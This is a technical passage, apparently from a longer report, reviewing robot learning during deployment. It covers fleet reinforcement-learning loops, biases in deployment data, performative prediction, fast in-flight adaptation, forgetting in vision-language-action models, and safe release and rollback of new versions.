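Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. They compared it with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations. On espresso and the most varied laundry, the robots trained with RECAP completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on everything except the varied laundry. The paper reports that one robot made espresso for 13 hours, but Physical Intelligence gives the times as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours.

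On T-shirts, two rounds of 300 runs each, without human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. On boxes, the rate dropped after the first round and then doubled in the second, so judging the method after one round would have been misleading.

The researchers also trained policies on the same data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions little weight in training, produced slow policies. PPO needed very small updates to stay stable and did not perform well. RECAP did worse when trained only on demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous runs.

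### SOP: sending new policies within minutes

A robot waiting to be retrained keeps repeating known mistakes. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that shortens the wait. Robots upload each finished run to a central computer, which trains continuously and sends back new weights. A robot typically receives them within seconds to tens of seconds and switches policy only between runs, so no recording mixes two policies.

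SOP can use different learning methods. The researchers tried it with RECAP and with HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail. Every training batch mixes new recordings with old demonstrations and gives each task equal weight. Within a task, the share of new data is

share = exp(α·L_new) / (exp(α·L_new) + exp(L_old))

where L_new and L_old are the average losses over the last 200 training steps, and α is above 1 to favour new data. With α = 1.5, losses of 0.6 on new data and 0.2 on old give a share of 67%. If the loss on new data falls to 0.2, the share falls to 52%. The system keeps it between 20% and 80%, so old demonstrations never disappear from training.

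Ten robots shared one policy for restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. After three hours of training with HG-DAgger, the policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials, depending on the task. RECAP performed worst relative to HG-DAgger on groceries, perhaps because a value function is hard to learn for so many different objects.

The robots' own experience improved performance far more than extra demonstrations did. For a model pretrained on half the usual data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised grocery success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, so a fleet of four robots would have collected up to 12 robot-hours.

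One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, and four robots took 72. That is 2.4 times as fast, which is less than the nearly linear benefit Pan and colleagues describe for a larger fleet. About 70% of the test objects had also appeared during the online training, so the test provides little evidence of how well the robots handle unfamiliar products.

### Learning While Deploying: two buffers and a cautious critic

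*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) uses the same kind of infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Sixteen two-armed robots trained one policy for eight tasks. Four were short grocery tasks, and the other four (making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes) took three to five minutes each.

The system keeps two replay buffers. The offline buffer holds 652 hours of older data, including 337 hours of demonstrations, 39 hours of failed runs, and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The online buffer fills with about 60 robot-hours during a four-hour session. Training batches draw about equally on both buffers, so by the end of the session an hour of new experience appears roughly 11 times as often as an hour of old data.

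A critic, which is a network that scores actions, learns the chance that an action leads to success. Its training target must say how good the next state is. Taking the highest score over all possible actions would reward actions the robots have never tried and whose scores may be far too high. The system instead considers the scores of recorded actions and takes a quantile:

target = reward + γᴴ · (τ-quantile of the scores in the next state)

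Here H is the number of time steps in a chunk of actions and γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.9, the target is the score that 90% of recorded actions fall below. The system lowers τ as the scores become more uncertain, which makes the target more cautious.

The policy then shifts towards actions with higher scores, but a penalty keeps it close to a fixed copy trained on demonstrations. The online stage changes only the part of the VLA that generates actions and leaves the part that interprets images and language frozen.

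| Training | Grocery tasks (%) | Long tasks (%) | All eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84 | 68 | 76 |
| HG-DAgger | 96 | 73 | 85 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 95 | 77 | 85 |
| Learning While Deploying, offline stage | 97 | 79 | 88 |
| The same, after the online stage | 99 | 91 | 95 |

Twelve of the 19 points of overall improvement came from the offline stage, before the four-hour online session began. On the long tasks, the two stages contributed about equally.

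The 95% is a score that includes partial credit on long tasks, where each step scores 1 if the robot does it cleanly, 0.5 if it needs one retry or does it slightly imperfectly, and 0 if it fails. A robot that failed one step in ten, independently, would score 90% but complete all the steps of a six-step task only 53% of the time.

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced the distribution of scores with a single estimate per state, which lowered the long-task result from 91% to 78%. Fixing τ at its average value lowered the result across all eight tasks by 4 points in the offline stage.

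### Collective Experience Learning: failures as search queries

The three systems above used human corrections in most of their experiments, but it is hard to add trained operators as fast as robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) stops using human corrections once the loop has started. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, starts from a VLA trained first on demonstrations and then with HG-DAgger. After that, the robots copy only their own successful runs, and their failures determine which parts of those runs they practise most.

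When a run fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It searches the successful runs for stretches that look similar in the camera images and the joint positions, allowing for differences in speed. It selects the ten best matches, extends each by a second on either side, and raises the priority of the action chunks they contain:

w ← ρ·w + (overlap with the selected stretches)

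A chunk's overlap is the fraction of it that lies inside each stretch, summed over the stretches. Training samples each chunk in proportion to its priority w. With ρ = 0.88, a priority halves after about five searches if no further failure renews it. If robots keep dropping the charging cable, for example, training concentrates on runs in which another robot placed it correctly.

The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials, on two robots of the same model that had supplied no training data:

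| Task | Robots in training | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 97.5 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2 | 98.3 |

Six people operating the robots remotely averaged about 81% on the same tasks. RECAP averaged about 86%, and RLT, which learns adjustments to a frozen VLA's actions, averaged about 85%. Both started from the same policies as the new method, but RECAP had only one round of training and RLT only one robot, so the comparison does not show how they would perform with equal resources.

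Smaller fleets sometimes made the policy worse. With eight robots, the success rates for stool assembly and phone packaging both fell below their starting levels. Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having more robots from that of having more data.

The ablations used phone packaging with 16 robots:

| Version | Success (%) |
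|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2 |
| Full method | 86.7 |
| All successes sampled equally, without searches | 64.2 |
| Selected stretches not extended | 57.5 |
| New policy every 100 training steps instead of 500 | 75.0 |
| New policy every 1,500 steps | 80.0 |
| Priorities fade faster (ρ = 0.80) | 70.8 |
| Priorities fade more slowly (ρ = 0.95) | 82.5 |

Four of the six variants scored below the starting policy, two of them by a margin that was probably too large to be chance. The gains therefore depend on choosing the settings carefully, and a team that copies only the general idea could end up with a worse robot.

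With 96 robots running, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the system restarted each robot separately, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of robot time to faults. If every update had waited for one run from every robot, the fleet would have collected only a third as many runs.

### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

All four systems were tested on the kinds of task they had trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, November 2026) examines performance on tasks outside the training set. In simulation, π0.5 had to pick up household objects in different rooms, with training sets of 1 to 144 tasks. The original model succeeded about 30% of the time.

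They compared three ways to learn from the robot's runs. The simplest fine-tunes the policy on successful runs. Another leaves the policy unchanged but has a critic choose the best of 32 proposed actions. The third, OGPO, uses the critic to train the policy itself.

Training on a single task made the policy worse at picking up other objects. As the number of tasks grew, both critic-based methods began to improve performance on tasks they had not trained on, by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new rooms and 39 points for new objects. Copying successful attempts transferred least to untrained tasks. Variety in the objects mattered more than variety in the rooms, because different shapes require different grasps. Training with one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects.

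Some losses do not show in the averages. OGPO did better than the original model on forks, which resemble the spatulas in its training set, but far worse on wine bottles. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark with less similar tasks, a larger training set reduced forgetting but did not improve performance on new tasks.

Korniak and colleagues also found that critics predicting a whole distribution of outcomes worked poorly across many tasks. Such a distribution was central to Wang and colleagues' Learning While Deploying, but they used it only to set targets for an ordinary critic. Nobody has yet repeated the transfer experiment on real robots.

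### What people still do

| System | Tasks | Human work during the loop | Length of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Laundry, boxes, espresso; separate policies | Labels, resets, most corrections | Two rounds for shirts and boxes |
| SOP | Groceries, laundry, boxes; one policy | Corrections, resets | 3 hours |
| Learning While Deploying | Eight; one policy | Labels, corrections, resets | 4 hours |
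| Collective Experience Learning | Five; separate policies | Labels, resets | One working day for phone packaging |

The 96-robot fleet completed 9,834 runs in a day. Operators had to judge the result of each run and put the manual, charger and phone back in place before the next one. A household robot would have nobody to do this, and a delivery vehicle that has run over a flower bed cannot reset the scene. SOP's figures for tasks per hour leave out the time people spend on resets, so they overstate how much work a customer would get from the robots.

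The researchers tested their policies soon after training, on the same model of robot and mostly in the same surroundings. Such tests suit a factory that can retrain every week, but they do not show whether a policy still works after months of wear, or whether a loop that improves a policy for a day will keep improving it for a year. Wang and colleagues add that their method does not model safety explicitly. A robot making tea may break a cup while exploring, but the delivery vehicle cannot explore in the same way among pedestrians.

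### How deployment data mislead

A fleet's recordings are a biased sample of what its robots face, because people take over where they expect trouble. The delivery vehicle's supervisors may watch more closely outside a school than on a quiet street, so most corrections will come from near the school even if the policy makes more mistakes elsewhere. Physical Intelligence notes that corrections are only as good as a person's ability to spot the right moment to step in.

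When a person takes over, the data also don't show what would have happened without help. In Learning While Deploying, a run that a person rescues counts as a success if it ends well. Suppose people rescue nine out of ten runs in which the gripper holds a cup at a bad angle. The critic may then rate that angle as fairly safe because its estimate includes the help, and the rating will be wrong when nobody is supervising the robot.

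Operators differ from one another too. In the phone-packaging study, HG-DAgger with a single robot sometimes did worse than demonstrations alone, possibly because the policy had adapted to one operator's habits. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, point out that corrections can be consistent in some directions and variable in others. For each action dimension i, they predict the average human correction and its spread σᵢ, then penalise the policy by

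(1/D)·Σᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ)²/σᵢ²

where aᵢ is the policy's action, hᵢ the predicted human action and D the number of dimensions. If operators agree on the height of a plug to within 1 millimetre but vary by 10 millimetres in how far they reach, a 5-millimetre difference adds 25 to the sum for height and 0.25 for reach. The policy can then look for a better reach while keeping the height. Over three real tasks and one simulated one, this method averaged 91% success, compared with 58% for RLT with the same amount of online data.

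Keeping only successful runs creates a different bias. Suppose the delivery vehicle attempts 900 easy crossings and succeeds in 98% of them, and 100 difficult ones and succeeds in 40%. Difficult crossings are 10% of the attempts but only 40 of the 922 successes, or 4.3%. Those 40 were probably also the easiest of the difficult crossings. Difficult crossings therefore make up a smaller share of the policy's training data than of the vehicle's actual attempts, and the gap can grow with each round of training.

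This may be why phone packaging fell to 64.2% when training sampled all successes equally. Using failures to choose what to practise counteracts the bias, but only where some robot has already succeeded. If no vehicle has crossed a particular junction safely, there is no success to copy, so an operator has to demonstrate the crossing.

The delivery team can reduce these biases by recording why each takeover happened and by keeping failed runs for the value function. It should also have operators label a random sample of ordinary moments, including ones where nobody stepped in. The team can stage rare situations on a closed street, as Amin and colleagues did when they laid T-shirts in a position their policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 runs, the policy folded them correctly 97% of the time.

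### When repeated retraining settles down

Even unbiased data would change after each update if people respond to the new policy. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction, because the prediction influences the data later used to judge it. They asked when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, meaning a model that is the best choice for the data that results from deploying it.

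Suppose the delivery vehicle waits θ seconds for people to cross in front of it. The longer it waits, the more people step out, and the best waiting time for the resulting crowd is 1 + aθ seconds. The team starts with no wait and retrains after each round:

| Reaction | Waiting time after each round (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Tends to 2 |
| a = 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without limit |

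At 2 seconds with a = 0.5, the best response is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 seconds, so retraining changes nothing. As with the safety margin around pedestrians, whether repeated retraining settles depends on how strongly people react.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. The distance to the stable point shrinks in every round by at least the factor

εβ/γ

whenever this is below 1. Here ε is how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model, β is how strongly the loss gradient responds to changes in the data or the model, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so in the example the condition is simply that a is below 1. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. It also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, although real pedestrians may remember last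 month's.

When a robot folds T-shirts, a new folding policy changes which creases appear, but the right way to handle each crease stays the same. A network that can handle all of them therefore has a stable solution to learn, and a is close to zero. Laundry is an easier case for these loops than driving among people, who learn what to expect from a robot and adjust their behavior.

Mixing in old data makes the loop more stable but can leave it with the wrong answer. Suppose half of each training set consists of the original recordings, where the best wait was 1 second, and half comes from the current policy. With a = 1.2, the next waiting time is

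0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1.2θ) = 1 + 0.6θ

The waiting time now goes from 1 to 1.6 to 1.96 seconds and eventually settles at 2.5. But people used to a 2.5-second wait need 1 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4 seconds, so the vehicle still sets off too early at every crossing. Learning While Deploying draws about half of each training batch from old data, and SOP draws at least a fifth, so both could have this problem wherever people adapt to the robot.

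A stable point may also be worse than some other policy. A vehicle that waits 2 seconds suits the pedestrians whose behavior it has shaped, but a different signal, such as a light that shows when the vehicle is about to move, might have stopped them from stepping out. Retraining on the current data will not reveal this, because the data contain no pedestrians who have seen the light.

The team can check which case it is in by comparing successive updates. In the example without old data, the waiting time changes by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 seconds when a = 0.5, and by 1, 1.2 and 1.44 seconds when a = 1.2. The team must leave enough time between updates for people to get used to the new behaviour, or it will measure their reaction to the previous policy. If the changes keep growing, the team should set a constant waiting time by hand and find another way to keep people from stepping out.

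## Adapting to new conditions and adding skills without losing old ones

Even the fastest of these training loops needs hours of practice to improve a policy, while a gust can push a drone off its path within a second. Engineers therefore often let the machine adjust a small part of its software as it runs, and retrain the whole network every few weeks. The small adjustment is quick because it involves little learning, but for the same reason the machine can't learn anything very new from it. Retraining can add a skill but can also erase others.

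### Adjusting a few numbers in flight

A machine that adapts within seconds has little data. Five seconds of flight at 50 readings per second gives 250 readings, and consecutive ones are similar. They may be enough to estimate five coefficients, but they are far too few to estimate the 10,000 weights of even a small network.

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, left only a few coefficients to learn in the air. Their drone predicts the force of the wind as

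f = φ(x)·a

Here x contains the drone's velocity, tilt and motor commands, φ is the output of a network, and a is a short list of coefficients that describes the current wind. The training data for φ came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six constant wind speeds up to 6.1 metres per second. During training, a second network predicted the wind condition from φ, and the first network was penalised when the prediction was correct. This pushed the information about the wind out of φ and into a.

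φ stays frozen during flight. A credit-card-sized on-board computer updates *a* 50 times per second, using the drone's distance from its path and the gap between the predicted and measured force. The table gives the drone's average distance, in centimetres, from a figure-of-eight path. INDI is an established controller that estimates the disturbing force directly.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
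|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The last three columns show winds not used in training. The learned features reduced the error by 42% in still air but by only 22% in the strongest wind, so they helped less when conditions were far from the training data. In varying wind they reduced it by 43%. O'Connell and colleagues explain that controllers without such features always lag slightly behind the force they estimate. The adaptation rule also pulls the coefficients gently towards zero, which lets the researchers prove that the system is stable even when smooth flight gives the drone little information. Older adaptive controllers could suddenly start oscillating in that situation.

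A legged robot can adapt without changing any weights. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) first trained a walking policy in a simulator that supplied 17 numbers describing friction, payload and other properties. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers for the policy. A real robot can't measure friction directly, so they trained a second network to infer the eight numbers from the last half second of commands and movements. These help because how far a leg falls short of its commanded movement depends on the ground and the load. As in DAgger, they collected the second network's training data while the simulated robot walked using that network's own imperfect estimates.

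On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times per second and the policy acts a hundred times per second. The simulator contained no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground, but the robot never failed in trials on sand, mud and tall grass. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and 80% of trials crossing rubble and pebbles.

Newer drone controllers use the same idea. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one network to imitate all the policies. The network has only 2,084 parameters and a memory of its recent flight. It flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and adapted to each within milliseconds. In *MAVEN* (2026), researchers attached magnets to a drone while it hovered, raising its mass from 330 to 550 grams, and a single policy coped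 with the change.

Other recent systems do change weights. The drone in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adjusts 100 numbers, equal to about 1% of its network. With 35% extra mass, it regained its planned height in about seven seconds, while the same drone without adaptation stayed too low. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) retrains the policy every five seconds in a simulator corrected with the last two to five seconds of flight data. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) uses a similar method, which takes about nine seconds per update on a powerful graphics card on the ground. Retraining no longer has to take weeks for small controllers with a good simulator, but a VLA has billions of weights and no simulator that accurate.

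A fast adjustment works best when engineers know in advance what can change and can express it in a few numbers. The delivery vehicle could keep a braking factor c, its estimate of actual braking as a share of normal braking. After each stop it would apply

c ← c + 0.2·(measured share − c)

If wet leaves cut braking to two thirds of its previous level, c moves about two thirds of the way to its new value in five stops. A larger step would speed this up, but a single faulty speed reading would then change c more. Because overestimating grip is more dangerous than underestimating it, the team could let c fall quickly and rise slowly. No value of c would teach the vehicle to follow a police officer's hand signals, which requires new examples and retraining.

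### Adapting perception without labels

The vehicle can correct the braking factor after each stop, but it gets no similar feedback for its camera network, such as confirmation that a shape in the fog was a pedestrian. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network during use from unlabelled images alone.

One method updates the normalisation statistics. Many image networks subtract the mean from each internal feature and divide by its standard deviation, using values from the training data. Fog shifts the features, and recomputing the mean and standard deviation from current images can undo much of the shift. Tent, a method from 2021, also adjusts a scale and an offset for each feature to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

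H = −Σ p_c·ln p_c

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. A 60:40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, a 90:10 prediction has 0.33, and a completely certain one has zero. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than hesitant ones.

Both methods need a varied batch of images. Suppose a feature is about 10 when a pedestrian is present and 0 otherwise, and half the training frames show pedestrians. The mean and standard deviation are both 5, so normalisation turns 10 into +1 and 0 into −1. On a crowded shopping street, every frame in a batch has a pedestrian, and the feature ranges only from about 9 to 11. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from this batch gives a typical frame a value of 0 and some frames a value of −1, which in training corresponded to a frame with no pedestrian.

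Entropy minimisation can fail more permanently. If a network labels every image "pedestrian" with certainty, its predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible, so minimising entropy can push the network towards doing this. Images of other things in a varied batch counteract this drift, but an hour on the shopping street provides few of them. The network may then keep predicting pedestrians after the vehicle turns into an empty lane.

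Yuan and colleagues, who introduced a method called RoTTA in 2023, tested adaptation on a stream of distorted photographs from ten classes. Images of the same class tended to follow each other, and the distortion changed over time. Without adaptation, the network misclassified about 44% of the images. Updating the normalisation statistics raised the error to 75%, and Tent raised it to 86%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. RoTTA reduced the error to 25% by updating the statistics slowly and learning from a small memory balanced across the predicted classes.

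Those streams were still artificial. *ADVMEM* (2025) instead builds its test from video tracks of real objects whose appearance changes gradually, and aims to prevent a network from adapting too far to its current input. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) separates two easily confused difficulties, changes in conditions over time and similarity between neighbouring images. Different methods address each, so a good score on slowly changing weather doesn't show that a method can handle consecutive frames.

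The delivery team could average the statistics over an hour, which would give a far larger effective sample size than one batch of consecutive frames. But fog can arrive in ten minutes, too quickly for a one-hour average to keep up. For a pedestrian detector, it is safer to train on foggy images in advance and keep the weights fixed in service.

### Learning new skills one after another

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data alone. Researchers often measure it by backward transfer, the average change in performance on old tasks after the robot has learnt the newest one:

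BWT = (1/(K − 1))·Σⱼ (c_{j,K} − c_{j,j})

Here K is the number of tasks so far, c_{j,j} is the score on task j just after learning it, and c_{j,K} is the score on the same task after learning task K. The sum runs over the first K − 1 tasks, and a negative result means forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained the VLA π0.5 on five tasks for one real robot arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. Five separate models, each trained on one task, averaged 86.9. A single model trained on the tasks in sequence averaged 31.4 at the end. Its backward transfer was −81.0, meaning that its scores on the first four tasks fell by an average of 81 points after it had learnt them. Those scores averaged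 18 at the end, so they must have averaged about 99 just after the model learnt each task.

Replay raised the final average to 97.2. The buffer held 100 recordings, a fifth of the number collected for one task. These were split equally among the earlier tasks, so each had 25 left by the fifth task. One training batch in five came from the buffer. On five two-arm tasks, the final average was 38.3 without replay and also 97.2 with it.

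Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. In simulation, they trained two VLAs with about 3 billion parameters each and three much smaller networks on sequences of ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. With replay, the VLAs forgot almost nothing, while the small networks lost 13 to 25 percentage points on average.

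The results are much closer when set side by side. The table gives the average change in scores on earlier tasks for VLAs, in points:

| Replay buffer | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | −56 to −76 | −69 to −81 |
| 0.2% | −58 to −75 | −9 |
| 2% | −12 to −18 | about 0 |
| 20% | −3 to +2 | about +2 |

Both groups found severe forgetting without replay and almost none with the largest buffer. The rows for smaller buffers are harder to compare. A 0.2% buffer holds ten isolated moments from each earlier task in the simulation study but one complete recording of each in the real experiment. The simulation study also averages the losses over all later stages of training, rather than using only the final stage, and draws half of its training data from the buffer. The title's "surprisingly resistant" describes VLAs with replay. Without replay, losses were still 54 to 77 points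 when training penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

How often training uses the buffer matters as much as the buffer's size. When Zhu and colleagues drew 5% of batches from the buffer, backward transfer was −21.1. It rose to −8.8 at 10%, +1.5 at 20% and +8.7 at 50%. But at 50% the robot learnt new tasks less well, which left more room to improve on them later and so probably inflated the score.

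Replay also beat training on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps. With one arm, this joint training averaged 82.6. Most of the gap came from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay 100. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay 96.5. With two arms, replay's advantage was spread more evenly across tasks. But the experiments used a single random seed, so they don't establish that learning in sequence is generally better.

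A VLA's lost skills may also be partly recoverable. In the simulation study, one VLA retrained on an old task's full data regained its best performance on that task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small network needed between a third and almost twice the original number of steps.

### Testing the explanations

Zhu and colleagues offer three reasons why simulation studies may underestimate forgetting. The first is that real tasks vary more. The simulation results partly support this. With a 2% buffer, one VLA lost 53 points on the most varied set of tasks and between 12 and 28 on the others, but with a 20% buffer it lost only 6 points on the most varied set. Variety also mattered when Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks in a sequence of ten. Replay in 20% of batches no longer protected the two-arm skills, perhaps because training on one arm suppressed the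 commands to the other. Raising the share to 30% and replaying two-arm recordings twice as often limited the average loss to 2.7 points. Replay therefore still works on varied tasks, but they seem to need more of it.

The second explanation is that VLAs may already have seen the benchmark tasks during pretraining. Liu, Kim and colleagues trained a version that started from a vision-language model with no robot pretraining. With a 20% buffer, it lost only 1.6 points and learnt new tasks slightly better than the version pretrained on robot data (90% success against 86%). Familiar robot demonstrations therefore can't be the main reason for the low forgetting at that buffer size, although robot pretraining did help somewhat with the smallest buffer.

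The third explanation concerns action normalisation, which rescales every movement before training:

ã = 2(a − q₁)/(q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

Here a is the movement, and q₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of movements in a reference dataset. If these percentiles are −1 and +1 degree per step for a joint, a network output of 0.5 means half a degree. If they are −10 and +10, the same output means five degrees. Zhu and colleagues object that earlier studies calculated these percentiles from all the tasks in advance, including ones the robot had not yet learned.

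The same group compared five schemes on the real robot, using the same replay settings throughout. The table shows the final average scores that Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, report for two task orders per setting:

| Source of the percentiles | One arm, order 1 | One arm, order 2 | Two arms, order 1 | Two arms, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
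| The first task, then fixed | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
| Own data in training, first task in use | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Recalculated after every task | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
| Separate calibration recordings, then fixed | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 |

The earlier study's score of 97.2 therefore depended on a lucky task order. The first task, stacking bowls, used a wide range of movements. When pressing a button came first, its narrow range magnified some later movements up to twelvefold, and the score fell to 45.7. The robot failed to learn the later tasks but forgot nothing it had learned, so backward transfer was still 0.1.

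The best scheme uses eight recordings made before the first task, covering the kinds of movement the robot will probably need. The range has to fit, since widening it 2.5 times lowered the score by about 24 points. Hong and colleagues did not test percentiles pooled over future tasks. These would also be fixed and wide enough, so they would probably work well and could hide a failure that would occur in a real deployment. But pooling can't explain why replay prevents forgetting, because replay also worked with percentiles from the first task alone.

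Neither study of forgetting measured skills outside its own task sequence, so a developer who adds a task to a household robot should also check abilities that came only from pretraining, such as recognising objects that don't appear in the replayed recordings.

### Releasing a new version

A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. The delivery team should keep a separate test for each condition the system already handles, such as night, snow and the crossing by the school, because an improvement on common drives can hide a loss on rare ones. If each of 40 such tests had a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, at least one would fail in 87% of releases even if nothing had got worse. The team can repeat a failed test on new simulated drives, but it should not release the version until it knows the cause.

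Safety limits need their own tests, because a robot that still remembers a task may no longer respect a limit. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a series of tasks while it had to avoid tipping over a nearby coffee mug. With CPO, a method designed to respect such limits, violations jumped when the task changed, even when the arm returned to a task it already knew and although the rule about the mug had stayed the same. Their own method avoided the jump but completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. Their other experiments also tended to show a trade-off between respecting limits and remembering earlier tasks.

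After concept drift, the team also has to prune its old tests and replay data. For example, it should keep its images of snow but remove braking points from before it fitted a weaker motor.

A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. Suppose a team has five vehicles that each make 20 drives a day, and it installs the new version on one of them. That vehicle needs 15 days to complete 300 drives. If none of those drives ends in a serious failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of drives with the new version do. The team should also compare the new version's minor errors with those of the other four vehicles on the same days and similar routes. If it used last month's figures instead, it would attribute errors caused by darker evenings to the software. Swapping the new version between vehicles keeps a defect in one vehicle, such as a scratched lens,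 from distorting the comparison.

To roll back an update, the team must restore the old weights together with the matching normalisation percentiles, camera calibration and alarm thresholds. The third row of the table above shows what can happen when a network trained with one set of percentiles runs with another. The team should also run the old version through the current tests to check that it still works. If the team installed a new camera in October, going back to September's software may be more dangerous than keeping the faulty release.

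Fast adjustments make version control harder, because a controller that keeps changing its coefficients is never quite the version the team tested. The team can define the version as the update rule and the permitted range of each coefficient, and test the vehicle at both ends of each range. The software then has to enforce those ranges, limit how far a coefficient can move in one step, and return to cautious defaults after a fault.

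Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes restricting the machine's actions when the world changes faster than its policy can safely follow. The method forecasts how far conditions will shift and calculates

ρ = forecast shift / largest shift the policy normally recovers from

When ρ exceeds 1, the permitted level of risk falls in proportion to the excess, and the software replaces any action above that level with a safer one. In the 1,000 steps after a change in simulated motorway merging, the full method reduced the share of unsafe steps from 6.9% to 4.4%. However, the traffic changed every two steps on average, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes, and the result provides little evidence about recovery from any one of them. Tomashevskiy also doesn't report how well the car merged.

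The delivery team can apply the same principle without a forecast. If the braking factor falls further in one day than it ever did in testing, the vehicle should drive at walking pace until someone has inspected the brakes and tyres.
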